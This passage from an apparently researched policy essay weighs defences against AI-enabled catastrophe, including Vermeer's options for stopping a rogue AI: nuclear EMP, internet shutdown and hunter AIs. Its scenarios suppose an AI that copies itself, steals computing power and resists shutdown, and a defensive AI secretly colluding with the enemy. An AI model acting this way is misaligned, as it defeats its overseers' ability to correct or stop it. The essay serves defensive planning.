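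He assumed a rogue AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He then looked for measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He therefore left out more limited measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify the target.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses towards the ground and might damage the electronics the AI runs on. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings block part of the pulse and many modern devices have some protection. It would also take many weapons, about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land if each explosion produced a strong enough pulse over 100,000 square kilometres.

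The pulses could do enormous harm to people by destroying the power supplies and communications they needed to survive and keep fighting. Other nuclear-armed countries would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. If the AI still depended on the public electricity supply, people could try to cut off its power with much less damage. If it no longer depended on that supply, it might have shielded machines and backups that survived the pulse.

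Shutting down the internet would be less violent. The goal would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. But the internet has few central points where anyone could switch it off. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt a shutdown.

One option is to interfere with the systems that direct traffic between networks, which would require control of most of the world's largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Another is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. This looks easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level are American. However, many computers keep their own copies of directory information, so most lookups might keep working for about a day. The directory exists mainly to spare people from remembering numbers, so the AI might not need it at all.

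The remaining option is to disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Destroying the busiest links would severely slow traffic but not stop it. A successful shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services. The AI's existing copies would still be running, and people would have to find them without the internet.

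The third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. They would have to keep changing to survive its countermeasures, and the rogue AI might find any off switch their makers included. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough freedom to defeat an opponent that obeyed no one, but would still have to obey people, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter would have an important advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

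Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests trying it first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear explosions only as a last resort. But the specialised AI would need the internet to reach infected computers, and it would need data centres that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might damage. A government that moved to the next option too soon could therefore destroy its best chance of making the previous one work.

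He concludes that none of these tools can be relied on, so it is important to prevent the situation and to plan with other countries beforehand. This seems right. Planning would also make smaller measures more useful, because many governments could cut off particular data centres at the same time without negotiating during the crisis.

### Interrupting a campaign earlier

Most other defences work by denying the attacker something it needs, such as secrecy, materials or the use of other people's machines.

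| Defence | What it interrupts | State-run route | Small-group route | Rogue route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Hiding, or blaming someone else | Helps; a state can expect retaliation | Helps; police can make arrests | Helps governments choose a response, but may not deter the AI |
| Hardened infrastructure and backups | Loss of power, water, food and payments | Helps | Helps | Helps, though a reliable grid may also power the AI |
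| Backup communications | Forged orders and loss of coordination | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Disease surveillance | Unnoticed spread | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Screening of DNA orders | Obtaining biological material | Helps little; states can make their own | Helps | Helps until the AI has its own laboratory |
| Disabling connected robots | Use of captured machines | Doesn't stop an army's own weapons | Helps | Helps until the AI builds its own |

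The first four offer some protection on all three routes. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* similarly argues that defences strong enough to stop a superintelligence in the middle of an attack would also protect against a criminal, a hostile government or a company using an obedient AI. Making the AI itself safe would not protect against these attackers, because a perfectly obedient AI can still carry out its owner's attack.

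**Attribution** is difficult partly because the evidence is scattered. An AI developer may notice suspicious requests, a cloud company an odd rental and the victim a break-in, but none of them sees how the events are connected. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that the most important gap in governing AI-enabled cyberattacks is a lack of evidence about actual misuse, rather than about what AI can do. Even OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. If companies had to report such incidents in a common format, investigators could connect them faster.

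**Hardened infrastructure** also protects against accidents, so governments have a reason to pay for it whether or not an attack ever comes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex, tightly connected system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and there may be little time to correct them. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records is better prepared for both a cyberattack and a faulty software update.

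If the AI has gone rogue, however, a power grid that is hard to disable could also keep it running. Grid operators would need to be able to cut power to one data centre without blacking out the surrounding city, and to do it by hand if they could no longer trust their control computers.

**Backup communications** would protect against deception as well as broken networks. The war in Clymer's story starts with a forged order to an American warship. A captain who could check the order over separate equipment might discover the forgery, if there was time and the AI had not compromised both systems.

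**Disease surveillance** would need to detect both "fast" and "silent" outbreaks. RAND (2025) describes a fast outbreak as one in which a lethal disease spreads rapidly from person to person, and a silent outbreak as one in which much of the population catches it before anyone shows symptoms. Hospitals would soon notice a fast outbreak, but finding a silent one would require testing sewage or samples from people who feel well. The weapons in *AI 2027* cause silent outbreaks, so counting sick people would give almost no warning.

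Suppose infections double every five days, and doctors discover the outbreak when 1,000 people have the disease. If a vaccine takes another 100 days and nothing slows the spread, infections would double 20 times, to about a billion. If isolation, masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, infections would double only five times, to about 32,000. People can start using some of these measures before anyone has identified the pathogen. Discovering the outbreak 25 days sooner would also help greatly, because only about 31 people would have the disease then.

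**Screening DNA orders** works earlier still. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against known pathogens and refuse dangerous ones. Screening is most effective when every supplier does it, and less effective against new designs that don't resemble any known pathogen. It could still stop many small groups, which have neither the skill to create a new design nor the equipment to make the DNA themselves.

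**Disabling connected robots** would matter more as more of them came into use. It wouldn't stop weapons that can't receive a signal, such as some V2Us, and the players in "Robot Insurgency" found that it would be hard to improvise.

### If the defenders have equally good AI

Defenders start with several advantages over a small group or a rogue AI. They own most of the data centres, factories and laboratories. They can openly inspect their own software, replace faulty equipment and ask a court for access to someone else's computers. These advantages are smaller in a war between governments, since the enemy also has laboratories and legal powers.

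To break in, an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders must protect everything. But once inside, the attacker usually still has a lot to do, which gives defenders more chances to detect it. Suppose it must take 20 further steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. The defenders will then detect it about 64 per cent of the time. However, if the attacker tries this against ten separate targets, it has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through at least one of them unnoticed.

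Whether one success is enough depends on the plan. A criminal willing to rob any company needs only one that fails to notice, but an attacker who has to disable a particular radar before an air raid must succeed against that radar. Each failure may also teach the defenders something they can use elsewhere, especially if their AI can find the same weakness in other systems and fix it.

Software patches may come too late to stop AI-run cyberattacks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the US Army's cyber command, told reporters that asking people to "patch faster" is unrealistic when AI can find and attack weaknesses so quickly. According to Breaking Defense, the army already uses AI to detect intrusions and wants AI agents that can stop them without waiting for a person.

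This is less dangerous than letting an AI choose whom to kill, because someone can usually reconnect a computer that an agent has wrongly disconnected. But some mistakes are harder to undo. A defensive agent might cut off a hospital in the middle of an operation, and an attacker could provoke false alarms to make the defenders shut down their own port. The army is considering how much risk to accept in different circumstances, and may give agents more freedom during a war than in peacetime.

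AI as good as the attacker's would also help defenders more against some attacks than others. A software fix can reach millions of computers within hours of being written, although updating old industrial equipment may take much longer. Even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, testing and manufacturing it might still take most of the 100 days, while the disease kept spreading. Equally good AI would probably help defenders least against a disease released without warning.

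Human defenders would have the greatest advantage against an AI that still had to build its weapons. A rogue AI needs factories and power stations before it can field a large robot army, and people already own nearly all of them. If AI sped up production equally on both sides, people would stay ahead as long as they noticed the threat and chose to respond. Their advantage would shrink if they had already put the rogue AI in charge of that industry.

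Matching the enemy's AI in ability is also not enough if the defenders can't trust their own, which might make a secret deal with it, as in *AI 2027*. Governments could reduce that danger by using more specialised systems that cannot act alone, but those might be weaker than the AI they were fighting. A state facing an obedient enemy AI would choose between the two kinds of system mainly on speed and reliability, while one facing a rogue AI would also have to judge whether the stronger system would join the other side.
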